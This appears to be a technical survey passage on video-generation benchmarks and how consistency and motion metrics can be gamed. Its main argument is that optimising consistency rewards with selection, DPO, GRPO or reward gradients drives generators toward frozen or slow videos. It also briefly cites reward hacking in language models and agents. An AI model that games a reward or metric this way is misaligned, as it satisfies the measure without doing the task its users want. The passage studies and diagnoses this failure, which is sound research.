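For newer models, the calculation comes out differently. The scores that Inbasekar and colleagues measured in 2026, given in the previous section, cover three of the four steadiness measures. Flickering is missing from that table, so the last column here shows how low a model's flickering score would have to be for freezing to pay. These figures are also calculations made for this text:

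| Model | Sum of three shortfalls | Half the dynamic degree | Freezing pays if flickering is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.284 | 0.440 | 94.2% |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 0.292 | 0.450 | 94.1% |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 0.335 | 0.480 | 94.6% |
| LTX-2 | 0.366 | 0.500 | 95.0% |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 0.282 | 0.490 | 92.3% |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 0.358 | 0.480 | 95.5% |

The lowest flickering score among the 2023 models was 97.60%. If the current models score at least that well on still scenes, none of them would raise its score by making every video static. At exactly 97.60%, doing so would lower their scores by between 0.9 points (Wan 2.1) and 2.2 points (Hunyuan).

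Most of the change comes from dynamic degree, which was between 42% and 90% in 2023 and is now between 88% and 100%. Smoothness has also improved, so there is less left to gain from it. Subject consistency has not improved, at least on these demanding prompts, where its shortfalls range from 0.14 to 0.17. The older models' shortfalls ranged from 0.09 to 0.16 on VBench's prompts.

The result depends on VBench's rule that it measures flickering only on still scenes. Flickering scores could be much lower on moving videos. An average change of 15 brightness levels per pixel, out of 255, would be enough for Veo to score higher by freezing its videos.

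But a generator could raise its score by freezing only the scenes it handles worst, such as a crowd or a fight, even if freezing all of its videos would lower it. When all the scores come from the same videos, as in this study, each video contributes to the average separately. A moving video adds 0.5 for its motion, so freezing it raises the score if its four shortfalls add up to more than 0.5. A video that already fails the flow test has no motion credit to lose.

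Slowing the motion can raise the score even more, because dynamic degree doesn't fall until a video drops below the threshold. All of LTX-2's videos count as moving, so its dynamic degree is 100%. If slower movement halved its three shortfalls and every video stayed above the threshold, its quality score would rise by 2.8 points with no change in dynamic degree. For current generators, the average still rewards slow videos, though it mostly no longer rewards motionless ones.

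VMBench's average does worse on this test, although VMBench is a benchmark of motion. The average weights five scores equally: perceptible amplitude, smoothness, object integrity, temporal coherence and common sense. According to the published formulas, the smoothness score falls when picture quality drops from one frame to the next, the integrity score falls when a body's proportions change abruptly, and the coherence score falls when an object vanishes or appears without a reason. None of this can happen in a frozen video, so it would score 100 on all three and 0 on amplitude.

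Even if a frozen video also got 0 for common sense, its average would be 60. In Ling and colleagues' results, three of the six generators scored lower than that, namely Mochi 1 (53.2), OpenSora (51.6) and OpenSora-Plan (58.9). For the other three, whether freezing would raise the average depends on the common-sense score, which comes from a model trained to predict human preferences and would probably drop for a frozen video. Freezing HunyuanVideo's videos would raise its average unless its common-sense score fell from 51.9 to below 22.

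VMBench's published ranking also contains an error that affects how much motion seems to matter. The table lists averages of 78.4 for Wan2.1 and 63.4 for HunyuanVideo, which ranks second, but the models' five scores average 65.7 and 64.3. Wan2.1 still leads, but by 1.4 points instead of 15. HunyuanVideo's subjects move more, with an amplitude score of 26.1 against Wan2.1's 17.9, so doubling the weight of that score would put HunyuanVideo first.

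### Multiplying consistency by motion

In an average, a perfect consistency score can make up for a lack of motion. A gate prevents this by reducing the consistency score itself. WorldArena's gate multiplies subject consistency and background consistency by

min(1, motion / γ)

where γ is the amount of motion required for full credit. A video with at least that much motion keeps its score, and one with half as much loses half.

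How strict the gate is depends on how Shang and colleagues measure motion. They take the average over the fastest 5% of pixels, v, and the threshold of 6/256 of the shorter side, τ, and put them through an S-shaped curve:

motion = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(v/τ − 1)))

The result is 0.5 when v equals τ, approaches 1 for fast movement, and stays above 0 even for a frozen video. With α = 5 and γ = 0.5, a frozen video keeps 1.3% of its consistency score, and a video moving at half the threshold speed keeps 15%. With α = 1 and the same γ, they keep 54% and 76%. The first setting rules out freezing as a way to score well, while the second only discourages it. Shang and colleagues don't give the values they used, so readers can't tell from the published scores how strong the gate was.

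A gate also makes low scores harder to interpret. WorldArena's example of poor subject consistency, a bottle that loses its shape, scores 1.2 out of 100. Its example of poor background consistency, a camera that suddenly jumps to a view from above, scores 0.65. Cosine similarity alone is unlikely to produce such low numbers, since even the spliced videos that Huang and colleagues made to find the minimum scored 15% and 26%. The gate presumably accounts for most of the reduction in both WorldArena scores, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the videos were wildly inconsistent.

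The gate has the same weakness as dynamic degree. It has no effect above γ, so a generator can reduce motion to γ without a penalty. WorldArena partly makes up for this because its overall score is the plain average of 16 measures, two of which (the 5% motion score and the whole-picture flow) keep rising as motion increases.

WorldArena's smoothness score works in a similar way. Like VBench, it reconstructs missing frames, but it multiplies each reconstruction's similarity to the real frame by ln(1 + d), where d is the average pixel difference between the two neighboring frames. In a frozen video, d is always 0, so the video gets the worst possible score, 0, while VBench gives it a nearly perfect smoothness score.

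The multiplication can also reward motion too much. A calm clip with a similarity of 0.95 and a pixel difference of 4 scores 0.95 × 1.61 = 1.53. A rougher clip with a similarity of 0.80 and a difference of 10 scores 0.80 × 2.40 = 1.92. The rougher clip scores higher because more of the picture changes, whether or not the prompt called for that much change.

The gate may not work at all for photometric consistency, one of WorldArena's measures. This measure checks whether textures are preserved when a program shifts a frame's pixels along the optical flow and back again. The score is 1 divided by the remaining error, times the gate. In a nearly frozen video the error approaches 0, so 1 divided by the error grows without limit. The gate never falls below a fixed positive value, so the product can still become very large, and it is then capped at 1, a perfect score. Subject consistency avoids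 this problem because cosine similarity can't exceed 1.

### Dividing errors by motion

*GameWeaver* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates gameplay videos together with the camera's path, and compares it with other generators on consistency and smoothness. Because errors are easier to avoid in nearly static frames, the paper adjusts the errors instead of the scores, dividing each video's errors by its relative amount of motion, r.

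To calculate r, a program takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and measures the mean flow over the whole picture between neighboring ones. It then divides by the median for a fixed group of generators given the same input, so a video with r = 0.5 moves half as much as is typical. The adjusted scores are

adjusted inconsistency = e / r

adjusted smoothness = 1 − (1 − s) / r

where e is a measure of geometric inconsistency between frames and s is VBench's smoothness score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A clip with a smoothness of 0.98 has an error of 0.02. If it moves half as much as is typical, its adjusted smoothness is 0.96, and if it moves twice as much, 0.99.

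Unlike dynamic degree and the gate, this method has no threshold. If a generator's motion and errors both fall by half, the adjusted scores stay the same. If some error remains however slowly things move, as is likely with any measurement, slowing down makes the adjusted scores worse. For a frozen video, r is 0 and the scores are undefined.

The method is exact only if errors grow in proportion to motion. Suppose a generator doubles its motion from r = 1 to r = 2. If the inconsistency rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the adjusted value falls to 0.075, so more motion improves the score. If the inconsistency rises to 0.40, because fast scenes are much harder, the adjusted value rises to 0.20, and less motion still scores better. Jiang and colleagues don't test which case is more realistic. Their measure of motion also counts warping and jitter, so some errors will increase the number they are divided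 by.

Among the nine camera-controlled generators compared, WorldStereo had the lowest adjusted inconsistency, 0.1254, just ahead of GameWeaver's 0.1257. But when 60 people each chose the generator with the best visual quality, nobody picked WorldStereo. Uni3C, which had the second-worst adjusted inconsistency at 0.2200, received 16 votes, two fewer than GameWeaver. This doesn't refute the adjustment, because the voters judged visual quality in general and first choices give little information about the generators in the middle of the field. But it does suggest that people won't necessarily like videos with good adjusted consistency.

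### When the prompt asks for stillness

For the prompt "a dog asleep in a field", a generator can correctly return a video in which almost nothing moves. Reporting motion in a separate column handles this best, because a reader who knows the prompt can ignore the dynamic degree of 0. In VBench's weighted average, the video would score 7.7 points out of 100 (0.5/6.5) lower than an equally steady video that counted as moving. A gate would cut its consistency score, possibly to almost nothing, even though the dog's appearance never changed.

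Dividing by motion has a different problem, which appears when the dog should stay still. If every generator correctly keeps it still, the typical motion is close to 0, and r mostly reflects measurement noise. If all but one wrongly make the dog run, the correct video has an r near 0, and the division greatly magnifies any small error in it.

Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem through their choice of prompts. VBench measures dynamic degree only on prompts that describe movement, and flickering only on prompts for static scenes. WorldArena's robots always have a task to do, and Jiang and colleagues test actions such as walking, turning and jumping. Each scoring rule is reasonable for its own prompts, but anyone who applies the same formula to a set that includes prompts that call for little movement will penalize correct videos.

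The alternative is to compare the motion with what the prompt asks for. DEVIL's controllability measure does this roughly, since a still video for a still prompt counts in the generator's favor. Jiang and colleagues do it in more detail for camera movements, splitting each prompt into separate actions. A vision-language model then checks whether each action happens, aided by an independent estimate of the camera's path. If all the actions occur but in the wrong order, the video gets half the points. A frozen video would fail such a check when the prompt says "turn left, then jump". In principle, the same method could pass a motionless video when the prompt asks for one, but the method depends on the judge model correctly identifying what happens in the video.

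## How optimizing a consistency score pushes a generator towards stillness

Suppose a generator makes many videos for the prompt "a dog running across a field". In 30% of them the dog is frozen in mid-stride, and each of these videos gets a consistency score of 0.99. In the other 70% the dog runs, and each video gets 0.90. Real scores vary more than this, but two values make it easy to follow what happens when someone uses the score to improve the output. There are five main routes:

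| Route | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | Scores for finished videos | Which video the user gets |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | Pairs of videos labeled better and worse | The weights, using a fixed set of pairs |
| Online reinforcement learning | Scores for fresh groups of videos in every round | The weights, round after round |
| Reward gradients | A differentiable score and a lot of memory | The weights, directly |
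| Guidance | Scores for half-finished videos | The course of a single generation |

In this example, the average score can rise only if the share of videos with a frozen dog rises. The routes differ in how much they raise that share.

### Choosing among finished videos

In best-of-8 selection, the generator makes eight videos and a program keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps a video of a running dog only if the dog runs in all eight, which happens with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The user therefore gets a frozen dog about 94% of the time. Even with only two videos to choose from, the user gets a frozen dog 51% of the time.

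Selecting among finished videos doesn't change the generator, so it can only return videos the generator would have made anyway. How much motion is lost depends on how many of the candidates are nearly static. Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made 64 videos per prompt with the generator Latte for *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*. They report that picking the best of 64 by a single measure often over-optimizes that measure, and warn that focusing on temporal consistency alone can reduce motion.

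By contrast, *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) reports no comparable loss of motion from selecting among the natural outputs of UniVideo, a model that edits existing videos. An editing model starts from footage that already contains motion, so it may rarely produce a static candidate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of videos in which a person or a scoring program has marked a winner. Training adds noise to both videos and measures how well the network predicts the way back to each clean one. Let e(x) be the network's squared error on video x minus the base model's error on it. The loss is

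−log σ(β[e(loser) − e(winner)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the network gets better at producing the winner relative to the loser.

In the example, 42% of random pairs contain one video of a frozen dog and one of a running dog. If the consistency score picks the winners, the frozen video wins every one of these pairs. The other pairs are ties, which training discards, so every remaining pair favors stillness. The label doesn't record whether the winner scored higher by 0.09 or by 0.0001.

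### Training with a penalty for change

Online reinforcement learning scores new videos in every round, so the training data change as the generator changes. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought this method to flow-matching image generators. Each update compares a group of samples made for the same prompt and makes the steps that led to the higher-scoring samples more likely.

A flow-matching generator normally has no such probabilities, because its starting noise fully determines the result. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at each step, and a correction that leaves the overall distribution of outputs unchanged. Any program that returns a number can do the scoring, including a tracker.

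DiffusionNFT, a newer method, doesn't need random steps. It converts each score into a probability that the sample is good, then trains the network towards good samples and away from bad ones.

Liu and colleagues also subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of outputs has departed from the base model's. This β plays a different part from the one in the DPO loss above. The generator that maximizes the average score minus this penalty has a known form. It produces each video with a probability proportional to

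(base model's probability) × exp(score/β)

Oshima and colleagues use the same kind of formula to steer a generator without training it. With β = 0.05, the score gap of 0.09 multiplies the odds of a frozen video over a moving one by exp(0.09/0.05), or about 6.05. The frozen share rises from 30% to 0.3 × 6.05 / (0.3 × 6.05 + 0.7), or 72%. With β = 0.5 it would be 34%, and with β = 0.02 it would be 97%.

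A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it limits genuine improvements in the same way because the formula contains only the score. The 72% is also the correct solution to the stated problem, so a better optimizer would get closer to it.

### How normalization magnifies small gaps

Flow-GRPO doesn't use the raw score in its updates. It uses each sample's advantage within its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

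If three videos in a group of four each score 0.90 and a frozen one scores 0.99, the mean is 0.9225 and the standard deviation is 0.039, so the frozen video gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the frozen video had scored only 0.901, the mean and standard deviation would change but the advantages would not, so a lead of 0.001 pushes the generator as hard as a lead of 0.09.

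More generally, if a share p of the group is frozen and the scores take only two values, each frozen video has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), regardless of the gap between the two scores. This advantage is largest when frozen videos are rare, and a single one in a group of 16 gets +3.87.

Normalization also weakens the KL penalty in the example, because the advantages of a frozen and a moving video always differ by at least 2, however close their scores are. A penalty with β = 0.05 is substantial compared with a gap of 0.09 but small compared with a gap of 2.

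The effect is smaller when the moving videos have more varied scores. If they score 0.86, 0.90 and 0.94, a frozen video at 0.91 gets an advantage of only +0.26. Normalization does the most harm when the moving videos have nearly equal scores, as with smoothness scores that all lie near 0.98.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the problem an illusory advantage. They show that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation, so the smallest differences are magnified most. Their experiments concern still images. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same amplification for language-model agents. When every attempt in a group fails, tiny differences in a secondary reward determine the whole update.

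Even after magnification, random differences partly cancel out over many groups, but a bonus for moving less accumulates because it has the same sign in nearly every group.

One response is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant discussed in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026). The frozen video's advantage would then be 0.0675 in the first group and 0.00075 in the second. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests dropping prompts whose samples all score about the same. Both changes reduce the effect of small score differences, but the frozen video still scores higher than the rest of its group.

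Replacing scores with pairwise comparisons, as Wang, Li and colleagues propose, makes an update less sensitive to noise, but it wouldn't help if the judge consistently picked the stiller of two videos.

### Passing gradients through the score

The routes described so far use only a video's score. The gradient of the score also gives the direction to change each pixel to raise it. If the scoring program is differentiable, training can backpropagate this gradient through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights.

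Backpropagating through every denoising step takes an enormous amount of memory, so researchers often backpropagate through only the last one. The early steps largely determine the motion, but training through the last step can still reduce it because the network uses the same weights at every step.

Guidance can use the same gradient without changing the model's weights. At each step, the program estimates the finished video from the partly denoised latents, scores the estimate, and shifts the latents to raise the score. Oshima and colleagues avoid gradients, which take a lot of computation for video. They try several random continuations at each step and keep those with the best estimated scores. A third variant, latent optimization, repeatedly adjusts a video's starting noise.

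Li, Gao and colleagues tested a reward that combines prompt match, preservation of the source video and temporal consistency, using it both to update the model's weights by gradient and to optimize latents. In the latent optimization, they first matched the appearance of an existing edit, then held the appearance terms fixed so that only the temporal term could raise the reward. Measured motion fell by 55%, while a CLIP-based measure of prompt match rose from 0.61 to 0.72, so checking prompt match alone would have missed the loss of motion.

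Training UniVideo's weights on the full reward reduced motion by 28% overall, and by 61% on the videos that had real motion to begin with. The 61% figure is probably based on very few videos. Li, Gao and colleagues report that their own motion-aware reward preserved more motion on every one of them, with a sign-test p-value of 0.016, which is what six out of six would give.

The result also depended on the generator. On CogVideoX-2b, training with the same combined reward increased motion by 19%, while a reward based on optical flow cut it by 88%. A consistency term in a reward favors still videos, but whether training produces them depends on the other terms and on what the generator can easily change.

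### Video Consistency Distance

Image-to-video generators take a picture along with the prompt and continue from it. Aoshima, Shinohara and Park (2025) designed *Video Consistency Distance*, or VCD, as a differentiable training signal for them. It compares the input image x₁ with a generated frame xᵢ in a video of N frames:

VCD(x₁, xᵢ) = (N − i + 1)/N × [W(A₁, Aᵢ) + W(P₁, Pᵢ)]

To get A and P, the program passes each frame through the early layers of VGG19, an older image-recognition network, and applies a Fourier transform to the output. The transform describes the output as a sum of waves. A contains the strengths of the waves, and P contains their phases, which depend on the waves' positions. If a pattern slides sideways and wraps around at the edge, A stays exactly the same and P changes.

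W is the Wasserstein distance, which compares two collections of numbers regardless of their order. The distance between (1, 2, 5) and (5, 1, 2) is 0, whereas comparing them position by position would give a large difference. Aoshima and colleagues chose these operations so that VCD would stay low when a dog only moves and rise when its color or shape changes.

Training lowers VCD, which reaches its minimum of 0 when a frame is identical to the input image. Aoshima and colleagues added the factor (N − i + 1)/N to prevent still videos. In a 51-frame video, the factor falls from 50/51 for the second frame to 1/51 for the last, which leaves later frames freer to differ from the image. But the factor is always positive, and a still video has a VCD of 0 in every frame with or without it.

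Aoshima and colleagues trained two open generators with VCD, using 100 examples, and tested them on the image-to-video version of VBench:

| Generator | Subject consistency | Dynamic degree | Camera motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 96.27% | 26.59% | 33.79% |
| Open-Sora with VCD | 97.94% | 17.56% | 24.64% |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 96.40% | 43.82% | 22.28% |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B with VCD | 97.12% | 39.27% | 20.31% |

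The camera-motion score measures how well a video follows the camera movement in the prompt. Open-Sora produced about a third fewer moving videos, and its camera-motion score fell by more than a quarter. Wan's declines were smaller, and the 95% confidence intervals for its dynamic degree overlap slightly.

Simpler distances did far worse. Open-Sora's dynamic degree fell to 0.00% when Aoshima and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance with an ordinary position-by-position distance, and to 2.11% when they kept the Wasserstein distance but left out the Fourier transform. With these rewards, training could easily arrive at the degenerate solution of repeating the input image.

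The evidence for the frame-dependent factor is weaker. Without it, the videos scored higher on a learned rating of motion than those from the untrained Open-Sora (2.78 against 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 4), but lower on consistency and visual quality. The factor evidently improved the videos, but this comparison gives no evidence that it prevented stillness.

Fifteen people also compared the videos in pairs. On one of three test sets, they found the VCD-trained Open-Sora more consistent in 33% of comparisons and the original in 9%, with ties in the rest. They slightly preferred the VCD version for natural motion on all three sets. However, their instructions were to judge how natural the motion looked without considering the prompt or the input image. A video with little motion has little that can look unnatural, so these votes don't show that the dog moved as much as the prompt required.

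### Over-optimization from language models to video

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward hacking in language models, calling it reward over-optimization. Later research found visible effects of it in image generators. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained an image generator on one reward model, the scores rose steadily while the pictures turned unnaturally dark. Training on another reward model led to oversaturated colors.

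Liu and colleagues had better results with their KL penalty. Their image generator's score rose from 63% to 95% on a test of object counts, colors and positions, with almost no loss of image quality. When they trained on a model of human preferences without the penalty, image quality didn't drop, but the images became much less varied.

Over-optimized video generators often produce too little motion. The 2025 technical report on the Chinese company Meituan's LongCat-Video generator, cited by Li, Gao and colleagues, describes a reward that caused static outputs. Rewards based on tracking subjects can also reduce motion. In *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026), one such reward lowered dynamic degree from 92 to 85.

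Rewards that don't measure consistency can also push a generator towards stillness. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) applied an image-quality reward to randomly chosen frames, and its measure of motion dropped by more than 10 percentage points. *NoisEasier* (2026), which optimizes the starting noise, reports that rewards for matching the prompt often favor static content. A single good frame can satisfy either kind of reward, so repeating that frame doesn't lower the score.

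Generators can also exploit rewards for motion. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes generators that raised a motion score by producing flicker and camera shake. It also reports that scores within a group become more similar as training goes on, so later updates depend increasingly on noise.

### Three failures with the same symptom

When motion falls during training, the cause may be that the score doesn't measure motion. In that case, a video of a frozen dog scores higher than one of a dog running correctly, even though the vision model is working properly.

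One can test for this failure by changing the motion without correcting any errors. Li, Gao and colleagues took edited videos and replaced the other frames with repeats of every second frame, then of every fourth, then of only the first. The average consistency score from DINO embeddings rose from 0.869 for the originals to 0.919, 0.950 and 1.000. Every frame still came from the originals, so the objects were no more correct than before.

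If that score averages the similarity of neighboring frames, repeating every second frame gives about half of the pairs a similarity of 1, so the rest must average about 0.84 for a score of 0.919. The score went up even though the changes between differing frames were larger than in the original. People preferred the original in 96% of votes.

Motion may also fall because moving scenes contain more real errors. Suppose a generator makes visible errors in 10% of slow videos and 40% of fast ones, and half of its videos are slow. Its error rate is 25%. If training raises the share of slow videos to 80%, the rate drops to 16%, although the generator is no better at either speed. A score based on perfect error detection would rise after this change, and many people would also rate the new set of videos higher.

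Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *DenseDPO* when people, rather than an automatic consistency score, chose between pairs of generated videos. They trained a generator on about 10,000 of these choices. In many pairs, one video was clean but nearly static, while the other had the requested motion along with distorted limbs or flicker. After training, subject consistency on prompts about human action rose from 88.23% to 91.45%, and dynamic degree fell from 83.69% to 72.55%.

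Comparing videos with similar amounts of motion separates this failure from a real improvement. If viewers find fewer errors among the fast videos after training, the generator has become better at fast motion, but if errors fall only in the overall average, it has mostly switched to easier scenes. Wu and colleagues built an equivalent check into their training data by deriving both videos in each pair from the same real footage, so that the motion matched, and having people judge each second separately. The trained generator reached a subject consistency of 91.60% with a dynamic degree of 84.73%, so the gain in consistency did not require a loss of motion.

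In the remaining case, the optimizer exploits mistakes of the tracker or vision model. An inconsistent video gets a high consistency score, or the generator avoids correct motion because the tracker fails to follow it. Running the tracker on real footage at different speeds would reveal such errors. After training, a second model not used in the reward should also score the videos, and people should watch the highest-scoring ones. If the training score rises but the second model's scores don't, and viewers see no improvement, the optimizer is probably exploiting such mistakes.

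VCD shows little sign of exploitation, since consistency improved both by DINO-based scores and in the judgment of human viewers. But its formula clearly has the first weakness, because a copy of the input image gets the best possible score. Aoshima and colleagues don't compare videos with matched motion, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from making calmer videos, which are easier to keep consistent.

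Reward gradients and gradient-based guidance are the most prone to exploiting the scoring model's errors. They follow any change in the pixels that raises the score, including patterns that the base model would almost never produce by chance. Online reinforcement learning can exploit an error only after it appears in the generator's own samples, but can then reinforce it in every round. DPO with a fixed set of pairs can learn only from mistakes in the labels of those pairs, and best-of-N selection can only pick a wrongly scored video that the generator has already made. This ranking follows from how the methods work, but Li, Gao and colleagues didn't test it, because their experiments measured lost motion rather than the scoring model's errors.

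Training can lead a generator to such shortcuts even without gradients from the reward. *LoGo* (2026) used DiffusionNFT to reward agreement between the frames of a video and a three-dimensional scene. With a reward for local agreement alone, the videos became blurrier and their colors duller during training. Smoother edges reduce measured depth errors and greyer colors reduce measured color errors, so the score can improve even when the geometry doesn't.

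## Scoring and training with tracked subjects

VBench's subject consistency score compares whole frames and relies heavily on the first one, so it can miss a fault in a small dog, or in a second dog that runs into view after three seconds. A tracker can address both problems by following each subject separately. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*, by Tongcheng Zhang, Jun Zhu and Jianfei Chen, presents DynSC-Eval, which does this for every subject that appears at any point in a video. They also used it as a training reward.

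### From a video to six numbers

A detector first finds the subjects, such as dogs or cars. SAM 2 outlines each one and follows it while it stays visible. A subject that enters later gets its own track. The program then cuts each subject out of every frame where it appears and turns the crop into an embedding with DINOv3, a successor to the vision model behind VBench's score. The distance between two crops is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so identical crops have a distance of 0.

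DynSC-Eval detects three kinds of sudden error, called inconsistency events. In a sudden appearance, a track begins in the middle of the picture and of the video, where the previous frame showed no matching object. A sudden disappearance is the reverse. In a severe mutation, the distance between neighboring crops of the same subject exceeds a threshold, normally 0.35. A dog that runs out of the picture does not count as an event, because its track ends at the edge.

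From the events and distances, the program calculates three local and three global measures. Lower is better for all six:

| Measure | Type | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Spike rate | Local | Share of tracks with at least one event |
| Event rate | Local | Events per 100 seconds of tracked time |
| Mean adjacent drift | Local | Average distance between neighboring crops |
| Endpoint drift | Global | Distance between the start and end of a track |
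| Mean reference drift | Global | Average distance from the start of the track |
| Worst-frame drift | Global | Largest distance from the start of the track |

The start of a track is the average embedding of its first four usable frames. The global measures cover only tracks of at least 16 frames. Suppose a video shows four dogs for five seconds each, and one of them changes shape twice. The spike rate is 25%, and the event rate is two events in 20 seconds, or 10 per 100 seconds. If the two changes affected different dogs, the spike rate would be 50% and the event rate would still be 10.

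To reduce noise, the program averages the embeddings in pairs (frames 1 and 2, frames 3 and 4, and so on) before it compares neighboring pairs. As the formula is written, whether it detects a mutation depends on timing. Suppose a dog turns into another animal between two frames, and the embeddings before and after have a similarity of 0.5. If the change falls between two pairs, the distance is 0.5 and counts as a mutation. If it falls inside a pair, that pair's average mixes the two animals, and its distance from the pairs on either side is only 0.13, which is below the threshold. The tracker may still lose the dog, which could produce another kind of event.

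### A test with moving shapes

To check whether the measures respond to known errors, Zhang, Zhu and Chen made 30-second videos in which 20 circles, squares and other simple shapes cross the picture one after another, each for about ten seconds. They then added errors to up to half of the shapes. Local errors made a shape pop up or vanish mid-picture, or turned it into a star for half a second. Global errors changed a shape gradually, for example from a circle into a triangle over six seconds.

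When they introduced both kinds of error together, the spike rate almost exactly matched the share of shapes with errors (R² = 0.995), while VBench's subject consistency hardly changed. The spike rate and endpoint drift also separated local errors from gradual ones well. With local errors in half of the shapes, the spike rate was 50% and endpoint drift rose only from 0.096 to 0.107. With gradual errors in half, endpoint drift rose to 0.250 and the spike rate stayed below 2%.

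Simple shapes on fixed paths are easy to detect and follow, so the test shows that DynSC-Eval counts errors correctly as long as the tracking works. Even moving shapes without any errors had an endpoint drift of 0.096, whereas a frozen video would have had a drift of 0. This is probably because the first and last crops show shapes that are partly outside the picture.

### Scores for real generators

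Zhang, Zhu and Chen also tested generators with 100 prompts about animals, pedestrians, football matches and traffic. For five-second videos, DynSC-Eval and VBench mostly give similar results. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between subject consistency and a low spike rate is 0.83, calculated for this report from the published scores. The main exception is the open model SANA-2B. Its subject consistency of 94.10% is similar to that of three commercial generators, but 19% of its tracks had events, compared with 13% to 14% for the commercial models.

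The disagreement is larger for three models that generate 60-second videos:

| Model | VBench subject consistency | Dynamic degree | Spike rate | Event rate | Adjacent drift | Endpoint drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive | 97.98% | 84% | 46.5% | 8.4 | 0.124 | 0.450 |
| Helios | 94.33% | 96% | 28.7% | 9.1 | 0.141 | 0.370 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 94.16% | 99% | 33.5% | 11.0 | 0.142 | 0.476 |

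LongLive has the highest subject consistency in the study, above even the commercial models' five-second videos. Yet nearly half of its tracked subjects suddenly appeared, disappeared or mutated. It also has the lowest dynamic degree in the study, so its high VBench score may come partly from videos with little motion.

The spike rate alone makes LongLive look worse than it is, because LongLive had the fewest events per second of the three models. The longer a subject stays in view, the more time there is for an event to occur. If events occurred at random and all of a model's tracks were equally long, the figures in the table would imply tracks of about 7.5 seconds for LongLive and 3.7 seconds for the other two. Subjects that move less tend to stay in view longer, though other differences between the videos could also explain longer tracks.

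Track length affects the global measures too. When the commercial models made 15-second videos instead of 5-second ones, endpoint drift rose by 26% on average, but adjacent drift rose by only 3%. The study relies on visual inspection, rather than ratings from a panel of viewers, to support its claim that its measures match what people see.

### What tracking fixes

Cropping removes most of the background and reduces the effect of size, since a dog that runs toward the camera fills its crop throughout. Each dog is compared with its own earlier appearance, so one that enters the video late counts as much as one present from the start.

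A change of pose still counts against the video. All the drift measures rise when the dog turns to face the camera, and they rise less if it turns half as far in the same time. In a frozen video of a dog, all the crops are identical and no track starts or ends early, so all six measures are 0, the best possible result.

A video of an empty field has no tracks, so nothing in it can fail. Any video with fewer or simpler subjects than the prompt asked for has some of the same advantage. A generator has fewer chances to make a mistake with one parked car than with a dozen cars at a busy junction.

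### When the tracker follows the wrong thing

SAM 2 can also keep following a region after the object in it has become unrecognizable. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) shows examples of this from a test of whether video models remember objects that have left the frame. The test uses 360-degree recordings, which show where an object went after it left an ordinary camera's view. A model receives an ordinary view in which, for example, a motorcycle leaves the frame, and has to produce another view in which the motorcycle should be visible.

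Their object-permanence score is the share of frames that pass two checks. SAM 2 must return an outline for the object, and a vision-language model must recognize the object inside that outline by comparing it with the real recording. In two of the examples, SAM 2 kept tracking a shapeless blob where the object had been, and only the vision-language model rejected it. In a third, the vision-language model mistook other trees for the target tree, but SAM 2 correctly lost track of it.

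He and colleagues compared the score with human judgments of which of two videos kept the object for longer. Across 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.944. They also ran real recordings through the same pipeline, and at least 99.6% of frames passed. The tracker very rarely loses these objects in real footage, but this test doesn't show how often it makes mistakes on generated video.

The choice of tracker also affects the results. After a switch from SAM 2 to the newer SAM 3.1, the new ranking of the 12 models had a correlation with the old one of only 0.78 for the parts in which the input showed the object, and 0.93 for the parts in which the object was out of view. Many of the scores for the visible parts are above 95%, so small tracking errors can easily change the order.

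The identity check is deliberately lenient. Its instructions allow changes in color, texture and details of shape as long as the object is still recognizable, so it should reject a blob but might accept a beagle that turns into a spaniel. It also doesn't penalize stillness. A model that repeated one good picture of the motorcycle would pass both checks in every frame. To catch that, the benchmark separately scores how the object's position compares with its position in the real recording. This comparison isn't possible for a video generated from a text prompt, because there is no real recording.

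### Counting lost points

An earlier benchmark, *ChronoMagic-Bench* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), used point tracks to measure coherence and measured change separately. Its 1,649 prompts are for time-lapse videos of events such as a flower opening or ice melting. A good time-lapse video has to change a great deal without jumping.

Their coherence score, CHScore, starts from the share of tracked points that are missing in each frame. The program ignores points that disappear because of the movement of the camera or an object. From the rest, it calculates five numbers, including the average share of missing points and the largest change between neighboring frames. The score is

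CHScore = 1 / (weighted sum of the five numbers)

In a perfectly frozen video, the tracker should lose no points, so all five numbers are 0 and the score has no upper limit. A frozen video of a closed bud would therefore score higher than any real recording of a flower.

The second measure, MTScore, is meant to detect this. A video-retrieval model calculates how well the video matches one set of sentences describing time-lapse footage and another describing ordinary footage. MTScore is the time-lapse set's share of the total probability, so if the probabilities add up to 0.6 for the time-lapse set and 0.2 for the ordinary set, the score is 0.75. Whether a frozen bud gets a low score depends on whether the retrieval model detects the lack of change. Yuan and colleagues found that almost all the generators they tested failed to produce large changes.

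### Judging whether the tracks look natural

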